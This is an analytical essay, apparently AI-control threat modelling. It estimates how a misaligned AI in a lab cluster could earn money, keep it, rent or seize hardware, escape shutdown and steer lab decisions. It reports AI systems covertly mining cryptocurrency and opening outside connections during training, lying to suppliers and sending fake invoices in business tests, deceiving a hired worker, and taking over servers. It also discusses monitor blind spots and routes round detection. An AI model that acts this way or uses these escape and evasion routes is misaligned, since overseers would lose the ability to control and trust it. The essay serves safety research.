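Mining cryptocurrency doesn't require finding buyers. Computers compete to solve a puzzle, and the network pays the winners in new coins without requiring identification. That probably explains why people who steal computing time so often use it for mining, even though mining pays very badly.

The bitcoin network issues about 450 coins a day to miners, who compete by guessing answers to a puzzle and win coins, on average, in proportion to their share of the guesses. In late 2025, miners were making about 10^21 guesses a second, nearly all of them on machines built only for mining. If an AI chip makes 10^10 guesses a second, the whole example cluster would make a millionth of the guesses and win an average of 0.00045 coins a day, worth $45 at a price of $100,000 a coin. The same chips would rent for $6.6 million a day.

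Some smaller currencies suit general-purpose chips better, though Ethereum, by far the largest of them, stopped using miners in September 2022. Suppose a chip earns a dollar a day, or about 4 cents an hour, mining the remaining currencies, which would have been generous in 2025. The diverted 1 percent would then make $365,000 a year instead of $24 million. Adding chips wouldn't raise income in proportion, because a currency's miners share a fixed reward. Monero, which is popular with people who mine on other people's computers, pays all its miners together 432 coins a day, or $63 million a year at $400 a coin.

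At least one AI has mined cryptocurrency on its developer's chips anyway. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes ROME, a model that learned to do software tasks by running commands and seeing what happened. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like mining. The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and they coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. Its logs showed that it had started the actions itself. In one episode, it opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. None of this was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

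The researchers write that the mining took computing power away from training and raised their costs. They do not report how much ROME earned, how many chips it used, how long it mined, which currency it mined or who would have received the coins. ROME may have earned nothing. The researchers describe the behaviour as a side effect of training a model to use tools, and nothing they observed shows that ROME had a plan for the money.

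So the case is good evidence that a model can divert chips without anyone suggesting it, but it provides no evidence about income. The team's first sign of the diversion was a firewall alarm, not someone noticing the missing compute. A model that used the diverted time only to think would have sent no mining traffic, so it would not have set off that alarm.

People have mined cryptocurrency on research supercomputers, and official records of two cases give both the value mined and the cost of the computer time. In a March 2014 report to Congress, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation described a researcher who used more than $150,000 worth of computer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. In 2020, an Australian court sentenced Jonathan Khoo, a former IT contractor at the national science agency, CSIRO, who had mined about A$9,400 in cryptocurrency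 with computer time that cost the agency about A$76,700. The researcher got back 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of computer time, and Khoo about 12 cents. At those rates, the diverted 1 percent would earn between $1.3 million and $2.9 million a year, but general-purpose machines had a better chance of winning coins then than they do now.

Mining cryptocurrency also requires an internet connection. In 2018, Russian authorities arrested engineers at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov who had tried to mine on its supercomputer. The laboratory kept the machine off the internet, and the attempt to connect it alerted security staff. We can't tell from these cases how often such schemes succeed, because nobody records the ones that go unnoticed.

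### Selling the copies' work

A copy's work could be worth far more than the chip it runs on. If Shlegeris is right that each copy might think like a skilled person at 15 times the speed, the diverted 1 percent could do the work of 15,000 people working around the clock. At $50 an hour, they would bill $6.6 billion a year, more than 270 times the rental value of the chips. But the copies would run out of customers long before they billed that much. Clients of Upwork, a very large freelance marketplace, spent only about $4 billion there in total in 2024.

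The copies would also compete with their own developer, because a customer who wants an AI's work can usually buy it from an AI company for much less than $50 an hour. The copies would have to offer something better or pass themselves off as people, which means getting through identity checks and sometimes video calls.

Whether the work would satisfy customers depends heavily on what they ask for. SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI published in February 2025, contained real freelance software jobs worth $1 million, and the best model earned about $400,000. The Remote Labor Index, published that October, covered a wider range of work, such as architecture, animation and product design. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a standard that a client would accept. Models have improved a great deal since then, especially at software. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra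 at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Epoch AI is only one employer, and a demanding one, and plenty of paid work is easier.

### Tests of AIs running businesses

Andon Labs, a company that lets AIs run businesses to see what they do, has studied this question for about two years. In Project Vend, its collaboration with Anthropic, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money in the first trial, in spring 2025. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff, and that they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. A shop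 in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, which Andon Labs handed to agents in April 2026, had high costs for rent and human staff and were still losing money in September.

AI models do better at running simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, haggling by email and setting prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go bankrupt. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, at $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the best model ended with roughly a quarter of that.

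An AI would hardly need a research cluster for this kind of business, because the computing is cheap. A simulated year cost $104 in fees for GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428, and $810 for Astra, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But to match the rental value of 1,000 chips, the AI would have to run about 1,700 vending machines as profitable as Sol's, each with its own site and someone to fill it.

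Some of the profit came from lying. Claude Opus 5.5 made up prices from another supplier, and one new supplier matched them. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers too. Simulated suppliers can't warn one another or call a lawyer, so these methods may work less well outside the test. The simulation can also understate what a model could earn. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model had recognised the test and suspected that bankruptcies and complaints were traps, and it placed orders too small to earn bulk discounts.

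Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* was a harder test, with real customers, in which three leading models each started five businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, and ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026 without human help. The models could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

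| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All fifteen AI-run companies lost money, and their twelve sales brought in $698, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Astra won by spending little, after concluding that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

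Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a rougher experiment in September that went no better. Seven models, each with $300 and a computer, spent 72 hours trying to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and lost nearly $3,200. About $2,800 of that was the cost of running the models, which an AI on stolen chips would not have to pay. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided them immediately, so nobody knows how many people would have paid.

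Three days is a very short time to judge a business, and few human founders turn a profit that quickly. But these results do show that today's best models cannot reliably use a bank account and a website to make money quickly. The experimenters also supplied the accounts, which an AI acting secretly would have to obtain itself.

### Trading

Trading requires no customers, and the best trading firms earn a great deal. Jane Street, which has about 3,000 employees, made $20.5 billion in trading revenue in 2024. An AI that could match such a firm would not need to rent out chips.

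But trading multiplies money the trader already has. Perhaps the best long-run record belongs to Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which averaged about 66 percent a year before fees over three decades, according to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). At that rate, $1 million takes almost 14 years to become $1 billion, and $24 million takes a little over seven. A superhuman trader might do much better with small sums, but large trades move prices against whoever makes them. Renaissance has long returned profits to Medallion's investors rather than let the fund keep growing.

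More computing time helps with trading analysis, but it doesn't provide capital or a brokerage account. There is little public evidence on how well models trade. In the autumn of 2025, the research group Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for about two weeks. Two made money, and the other four lost 30 percent or more. Those models are now old, and two weeks is too short to distinguish skill from luck.

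### Crime

Criminal income is harder to bound. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims worldwide paid about $814 million that year to criminals who had locked up their data with ransomware. Many thousands of criminals account for these totals, so a newcomer might hope for a small share.

But a single theft can be far larger than a typical share. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Renting out the diverted 1 percent would take more than 60 years to bring in as much. The price of chip time is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI could steal. The number of copies might matter here, since many can search for flaws at once. However, the models that broke into companies in 2026 got no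 money.

### Why stored-up thinking loses value

Copies in a sealed cluster could save their work as files and sell it once a connection opened. In a month, they might produce designs, programs and research that would cost someone else $10 million in AI time to reproduce. But AI time keeps getting cheaper, so the work may cost less to reproduce by the time they can sell it.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs V to reproduce today would cost about V/13^t after *t* years. The $10 million stock would be worth $5.3 million after three months and about $770,000 after a year.

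The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter, compared with 32 percent a quarter two years later. An AI in a leading lab would mostly be storing the newest kind of work, so at the faster rate its $10 million would shrink to $3.4 million in the first quarter.

Other measurements differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about 3-fold and 24-fold a year for two mathematics tests, and an earlier Epoch AI study that found anything from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. The 13-fold figure comes from a longer report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which bases it on data since 2023. A reader of the summary, who signs as Mira, raises a more basic objection. Mira argues that open-ended work also takes retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and that those costs probably fall much more slowly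 than the cost of a test answer. If so, checked work would hold its value better than raw output. Sealed copies can check proofs and some software, but very little else.

A secret may keep its value for longer. The price of an unknown software flaw depends on how few people know about it, so it stays high until someone else finds or fixes the flaw. That happens sooner as AI reasoning gets cheaper, because defenders can afford to search more.

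The one-year H100 rental price rose by almost 40 percent in five months, while the price of AI output of a given quality was falling. An AI with a choice would therefore do better to hold on to chips than to stockpile work produced on them, and to sell any finished work early. Selling early means contacting buyers early, which gives staff more time to notice.

### When the lab spends the money

The largest sums an AI could influence are the lab's own. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a model's advice changed where 1 percent of that went, it would redirect about $100 million in three months, compared with the $6 million that the diverted chips would rent for over the same period.

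This route removes most of the obstacles. Real employees sign the contracts, the lab's bank has already verified the lab as a customer, and the payments are ordinary business payments. But the lab owns whatever it buys. A model that recommends one supplier over another gains nothing unless it can later use the purchase or the supplier owes it something, so the $100 million is more a measure of the model's influence over the lab's decisions than of its income.

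### Keeping the money and spending it

An AI that earns money for itself needs somewhere to keep it. Banks open accounts for people and registered companies, so the AI would need a stolen or invented identity, or a human partner, who might be careless or greedy or go to the police. Cryptocurrency doesn't require a bank, but large exchanges check identities when someone converts it into ordinary money, and anyone can follow payments on most public ledgers.

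Thieves have struggled for years to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In 2016, a hacker stole almost 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex. In 2022, US investigators seized about 94,000 of them, by then worth $3.6 billion, because the hacker had laundered only part of what he stole. The North Korean hackers who robbed the exchange Bybit moved faster. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace about 69 percent of the money and had lost track of 28 percent. They had frozen only about 4 percent, so most of the money they could trace was still out of their reach. The North Korean hackers also have a state to protect them, which an AI would lack unless some government took its side.

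The chance of discovery lowers the value of even a steady income. Suppose the diverted 1 percent earns the full rental price, $2 million a month, and that each month brings a 20 percent chance that someone finds out and freezes everything. After a year, the AI has taken in $24 million but has only a 7 percent chance of still holding it. It would do best, on average, to stop after four or five months, with $8 million to $10 million and a 33 to 41 percent chance of keeping it. That averages about $3.3 million, which Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure roughly every 45 minutes.

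Spending the money as it comes in would help only if the purchases were safer than the account. Ten million dollars would rent about 400 H100s for a year, but their owner could switch them off. A theft as large as Bybit's would bring in about 450 times the $3.3 million at once, but the search for the thief would begin within hours.

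## Estimating how much hardware an AI could hold or acquire

An AI that controls the example cluster already has 100,000 chips, far more than it could rent with the few million dollars it might expect to keep. But the lab, its power supplier and the local authorities all know where those chips are. The AI would have fewer chips elsewhere, though they could keep running after the lab's machines stopped. An assessor therefore has to estimate both how long the AI could hold the cluster and how much hardware it could acquire outside the lab.

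### What it takes to shut a cluster down

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 megawatts, including cooling, which is roughly as much as 125,000 American homes. If the cooling stops, the chips overheat and shut down within minutes. Data centres typically store enough fuel to run their backup generators for a day or two, after which someone has to deliver more.

The AI could go longer without repairs. If each of the cluster's roughly 17 daily chip faults disabled a whole eight-chip server and nobody repaired them, about 60 percent of the cluster would still be running after a year. The real decline might be faster, because a broken pump or network switch can stop hundreds of chips at once. Even so, people who want to stop the AI can't just wait for its machines to wear out.

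Staff can cancel the AI's jobs through the program that assigns work to chips, disconnect the network or cut the power. Cancelling jobs is quick and loses the least work, but an AI that controls the cluster may also control that program. Disconnecting the network leaves the copies of the AI running. Cutting the power, including the generators, stops the copies whatever the software does, but the weights and the AI's files remain in storage. The copies could therefore start again when the power returns unless staff rebuild the affected systems first.

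The lab's executives can order a shutdown, and so can the landlord or cloud company if the lab rents its machines. The order has to reach someone who believes it. An AI that controls the company's email could make a real order look fake, so a way to give the order without using the lab's own computers would be sensible.

The lost chip time would be worth about $6.6 million a day at the H100 rental price. A company like Anthropic, which spends more than $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure, could afford that. Losing the work done on those chips would do more harm. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. They also note that AI companies expect an early lead to grow into a lasting one,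 which gives the companies a reason to avoid even one idle day. If the same machines serve customers, those customers would lose their service too.

If a one-day shutdown costs $20 million in all, it would be worth paying for a 2 percent chance of preventing $1 billion of damage. The person on call sees this differently, because the cost of stopping is certain and most alarms are false. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue when they should have stopped it. A shutdown order seems more likely to come too late than to be impossible to carry out.

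### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, a bill before Congress, would let the federal government give the order. It would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. If there were a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could later go to court. It would have to preserve the weights and activity records, and the department would check that it had complied. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, about three times the example cluster's daily rental value.

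A misaligned AI in a research cluster could cause several of the incidents that would trigger this power, such as interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. But a company is covered only if it offers the system to third parties, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and developed it using computing that cost more than $100 million. A model that only its developer uses has no customers or revenue, so it would not meet the first two conditions.

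The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack, though the draft is dated 13 July, before the attack was public. The department could extend coverage to unreleased models, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but removing the exclusion for tests would probably require amending the bill.

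In late November 2026, Lieu's bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. He wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. By then he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, who will have the majority. The Senate blocked a similar bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, in September, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

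Giella also reports an objection from Bill Gates, who would rather see mandatory monitoring. He told NBC News that AIs can't yet take over computers by themselves and resist being shut down. Models did take over computers in 2026, but people shut them out, so Gates is right about resisting shutdown, which matters most for a kill switch. A kill-switch law can still be useful before AIs can resist, since a company has to build and test the switch before it needs it. But Gates has good reason to stress monitoring, because people won't use the switch on an AI they haven't noticed.

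### Moving computing power out of the lab

If the AI sells the time of 1,000 chips at the full market price, the income will rent 1,000 similar chips somewhere else. Selling chip time therefore moves computing power without multiplying it. The number of chips it can rent outside is

N_out = N_in × (s/b) × k

where N_in is the number of chips whose time it sells, s is the price it gets, b is the price it pays and k is the share of the money it manages to keep. Suppose buyers of stolen time pay half the market price, the AI loses 20 percent of the money on the way, and its new host charges 25 percent above the market price. It then gets 1,000 × (0.5/1.25) × 0.8, or 320 chips. While the diverted chips are working for customers they can't run copies of the AI, so it has given up 1,000 copies inside for 320 outside.

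To make a net gain, the AI has to sell something worth more than chip time, or steal. If it stole as much as was taken from Bybit, it could rent about 62,500 H100s for a year, provided it could spend all the money and find that many for rent. It might also use other people's machines without paying, as OpenAI's agents did with 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but they kept the servers for only about two days.

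How a move outside compares with staying depends heavily on what the AI really controls inside. The times in this table are invented.

| The AI's position | Copies | Time before people end it | Copy-days of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes the whole cluster openly | 100,000 | 1 hour | 4,200 |
| Secretly diverts 1% of it | 1,000 | 30 days | 30,000 |
| Rents outside, after discounts and losses | 320 | 1 year | 117,000 |
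| Rents outside at full value | 1,000 | 1 year | 365,000 |
| Secretly commands the whole cluster | 100,000 | 30 days | 3,000,000 |

Shlegeris's preference for the data centre is clearly right in the last row and wrong in the first two. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* makes the same comparison with an AI that uses, for example, 25 percent of a company's computing power without anyone noticing. In the example cluster, that would be 25,000 copies, which would do as much thinking in 15 days as 1,000 outside copies do in a year. According to the essay, this is most plausible once AIs do most AI research and people know much less about what is running. The evidence so far is for something smaller. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

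Copies outside the lab would survive if the lab cut the power, which is a large advantage. Redwood Research expects such copies to fall behind, because other developers would have models of a similar level and far more computing power. A thousand copies would be about a thirtieth of the agents working at Anthropic in August. But Redwood also warns that the copies could make a pause in AI development unworkable, since people can't pause copies they don't control. The copies might also ally with a government that has plenty of chips and has failed to steal the model.

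Renting chips doesn't guarantee the AI's survival, because their owners can switch them off too. Suppose the AI rents from ten companies, and each has a 20 percent chance every month of noticing and ending the arrangement. Any one arrangement has only a 7 percent chance of lasting a year, but there is about a 51 percent chance that at least one of the ten will last that long. This assumes the companies never warn one another. If one recognised the AI and told the rest, the AI could lose all its rented chips in a day.

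An AI that had spread across the world would be much harder to remove. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools used against the rogue one. Because these options are so extreme, it is much better to stop an AI while it occupies one building. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research deals with what to do once an AI is operating outside human control.

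### Buying or building more

Even the smallest foothold outside the lab would need enough chips to hold the model's weights. The example model has 2 terabytes of weights and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would need at least 25 H100s, which would take four ordinary eight-chip servers. Renting four servers costs about $2,100 a day. Many small companies spend that much, and few of the obstacles that delay AI companies would affect a buyer of that size.

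| Obstacle | About 32 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage | Higher price or a wait | Probably a long contract | Orders placed far in advance |
| Electricity | About 50 kilowatts, in an existing data centre | 1.5 megawatts, in an existing data centre | 150 megawatts, often with a new grid connection |
| Customer checks | An account and a means of payment | A company, a contract and a bank | Close attention from lenders, suppliers and officials |
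| US rule on remote access | Below the threshold | Applies if the customer's company or its parent has its headquarters in a listed country | As for 1,000 chips |

The chip shortage and customer checks affect buyers of every size, but not equally. Short-term rentals were sold out in March 2026, so even a small customer might have had to wait. Identity checks seem to be the harder problem for an AI. AISI lists four abilities that a model would need to replicate itself on its own: getting its weights, installing itself on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and remaining on those machines. In tests in 2025, models did well on many of the separate steps but struggled with identity checks. Today's models are far more capable, but a check that requires a real person with a real document tests whether the AI has a human partner as much as how capable it is. Governments could require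 such checks for every rented server, but this would burden the many legitimate businesses that rent them.

Electricity limits only large buyers. In 2024, the utility Dominion Energy warned that new data centres in Northern Virginia needing more than 100 megawatts might wait up to seven years for a connection. A rich and determined company can go faster. In the same year, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, partly by bringing in gas turbines. An environmental group photographed the turbines from the air, and residents complained about the fumes. Such a project also costs several billion dollars and employs hundreds of people, so an AI could carry it out only as a company that the public knows about. (Hardware that the lab buys on an AI's advice avoids these problems, but the lab owns it.)

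Until the rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, US export controls restricted selling advanced chips to China but generally not renting them to Chinese customers from a data centre in another country. That policy dated from a 2009 official opinion, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

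"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. Data centres that are linked to work as one are counted together. Those already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or risk further restrictions.

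The rule would do little to stop a misaligned AI directly. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department office that issued it, says it is meant to close a way round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. An AI that rents through an American or European company is outside the rule however much it rents, and one that rents 32 chips is below the threshold wherever its company is headquartered. The rule may help indirectly, because Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to review how they check their customers, and an operator that asks who ultimately owns a company may find that nobody can answer. A separate part of the rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, so it could obstruct an AI that tried to buy hardware there.

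Determined buyers have evidently evaded controls of this kind on a huge scale. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At the H100's power use, that is about a million chips, ten times the example cluster. But the buyers in China faced one country's restrictions, and they were established companies with money, staff and a government that wanted them to succeed. An AI hunted by every government would have a much harder time. According to the same report, customers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the new rule, which suggests that restrictions work better once they also cover renting.

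### Robots and hired labour

An AI that rents chips doesn't need its own physical workforce, because the owner's staff do the repairs. It would need one to build a data centre, run a factory or keep people from cutting the power.

Robots can do some of this work, mostly in places prepared for them. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most repeat the same movements at a fixed station. In 2025, the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robots had worked ten-hour shifts at a BMW plant and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. They worked without a person steering them, but did only one task at one plant.

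Homes and building sites are harder for robots. The company Physical Intelligence showed in 2025 that its robots could tidy kitchens they had never seen, though not reliably. When the company 1X began selling its home robot that October, a Wall Street Journal reporter watched it load a dishwasher while a person controlled it remotely. The same month, Andon Labs had language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner on simple errands around an office, such as bringing someone the butter. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, compared with 95 percent for people.

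These results are at least a year old and probably understate what robots can do now. Still, loading parts is far easier than holding a building against the police. An AI that hijacked many robots would also depend on people to charge, repair and replace them.

Hiring people is easier. If each of the cluster's 17 daily faults took a technician two hours to fix, about five people working ordinary shifts could keep up. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model persuaded a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. Researchers helped it contact the worker. Human staff already work in the shop and the café that Andon Labs gave AI agents to run.

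People will also do physical work for distant employers they shouldn't trust. Christina Chapman looked after laptops in her Arizona home for North Korean IT workers who posed as Americans and held jobs at more than 300 US companies. The scheme brought in $17 million over about three years before the authorities stopped it, and a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in 2025. An AI could probably find helpers like her. But most people who take an ordinary job will leave when the police arrive rather than defend a data centre. Hired labour is therefore much more useful to an AI before people discover what it is.

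### Hiding and growing at the same time

The essay *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped AI has three conflicting tasks: hiding, improving itself to stay ahead of other AIs, and gathering money, allies, chips and robots. Large training runs and purchases make the AI easier to find, and gathering resources takes time away from improving itself. The essay compares such an AI to a start-up that also has to conceal its owner and its real aims.

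The example cluster illustrates how severe the conflict is. Suppose the lab trains its next model on all 100,000 chips for three months. The same run would take 25 years on 1,000 chips outside the lab. To finish in one year, the AI would need 25,000 chips, which would cost about $600 million to rent and use almost 40 megawatts. It could need fewer chips if its copies found better training methods, which they might be good at, but testing those methods also takes chips.

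A reader of the essay replied that large training runs are not hard to keep secret, since the public knows nothing about those at Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, two start-ups founded by former OpenAI executives. The essay's author answered that the companies providing the data centres presumably know their customers. Both points seem right. Those start-ups conceal what they train, but their existence and leadership are public. An AI could likewise be visible as a company without anyone recognising it as an AI. Hiding then depends mostly on having credible people represent the company, and it conflicts less with growth than the essay suggests, as long as those people keep quiet.

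The AI could also take the tasks one at a time, first lying low, then gathering resources, then training. The essay accepts this but objects that it takes longer than it would for an AI with unlimited computing power, while every rival project moves ahead. A longer wait also gives the AI more time to be discovered. Growing from 1,000 chips to 100,000 takes 6.6 doublings. Suppose the chance of discovery is only 2 percent each month. If the AI doubles its chips every year, it needs about 80 months and has a 20 percent chance of getting there unnoticed. If it doubles them every three months, it needs 20 months and has a 67 percent chance. At a 20 percent monthly risk, even doubling every three months gives it only about a 1 percent chance.

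So taking turns works if the AI grows quickly or is very hard to find, but fast growth tends to make it easier to find. The monthly risk would also rise as the AI grew, since a customer renting 50,000 chips attracts more attention than one renting 32. An AI whose only goal was to survive could stop at a few dozen chips and wait, perhaps for years. It would then fall steadily further behind the models that labs were training openly, unless those models or their owners helped it.

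The essay predicts that the escaped AI's main competitor will be an AI that never escapes. That AI pretends to be aligned and joins forces with the owner of a large AI company, who wants power as much as it does. It doesn't have to hide its training runs or data centres, because the company pays for both and wants them to grow.

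## Tracing influence through the lab's staff, products and next models

Copies of an AI in a lab's cluster could act on the outside world through the lab itself. Sceptics point out that the copies have no bank account and no authority to sign a contract, but the lab has both. It also employs people to turn its models' output into products, decisions and better models. If these staff act on the AI's recommendations, they carry its work outside and put the lab's money and reputation behind it, so the AI doesn't have to get past any network restrictions.

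This answers the sceptic only if the results serve the AI. A lab that follows its model's advice usually gets what the lab wanted, and a misaligned AI gains little by helping its developer sell more software. To gain power through the lab, the AI has to steer the results towards aims the lab doesn't share, without anyone noticing and undoing the change.

### How much of the work agents already do

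Pistillo and colleagues, of Apollo Research, use "handoff" to mean AI companies' growing delegation of their own research to AI agents. Handoff covers doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. They consider it complete when agents build their successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of that work.

AI influence has gone furthest in the lab's work itself. Anthropic has roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents, and Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that the company adds to its codebase. Anthropic also grades its research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On one of the upper grades, where Claude "leads", the agent completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve its work. Claude led less than 1 percent of the research work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August.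 Anthropic reports no measured part of its research in which Claude works fully autonomously.

Outside evidence is consistent with this. METR examined Anthropic from August to October. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and METR guessed that AI caused some 80 percent of the speed-up. Most of that came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise describes an AI that designs its own successor as neither here yet nor inevitable.

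People now review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' activity) each week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of those flagged. Pistillo and colleagues infer that people check at most one in a million of Anthropic's transcripts, and between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of those from OpenAI's coding agents. Both estimates rely on partial disclosures and count only dedicated safety reviews, not engineers' checks of an agent's code before they use it.

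The safety of this arrangement depends almost entirely on the monitors. Suppose agents at Anthropic sabotaged one transcript in 10,000, which would be 5,000 to 10,000 transcripts a week. If the monitors flagged half of these, sabotage would make up 2.5 to 5 percent of all flags, and a random sample of 50 flags a week would typically include one or two cases. If the monitors shared the agents' blind spots and flagged only one case in a hundred, the same sample would include one every 20 to 40 weeks. Staff don't choose flags at random, but other AI systems filter and summarise the flags first. Anthropic says it has not extensively tested that step.

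People still make most of the large decisions. Senior staff choose the company's general direction and decide whether to start a big training run or release a model. But in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people set only the direction. The company has told investors that it may require human approval for certain decisions, but it hasn't yet said which. It also has a strong reason to remove people from the process, because Claude's working sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for someone to respond.

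### Advice that staff act on

Someone can have the right to approve a decision without controlling it. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who always signs what an assistant prepares has only formal authority.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts give up real authority to an agent. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of working out what caused what) to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had paid for an advice service, and its board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. Each specialist worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to recommend either expanding or ending the service.

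The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the specialists didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If the four choices were independent, an agent this persuasive would get its way on all four about 55 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance.

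The agent had much less success when it argued for a final recommendation. The coin flip moved that result by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). Yet the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, but it still suggests how an adviser could settle a decision without saying much about it. Each choice of method moves the estimate up or down, and the estimate determines whether the service clears the board's threshold.

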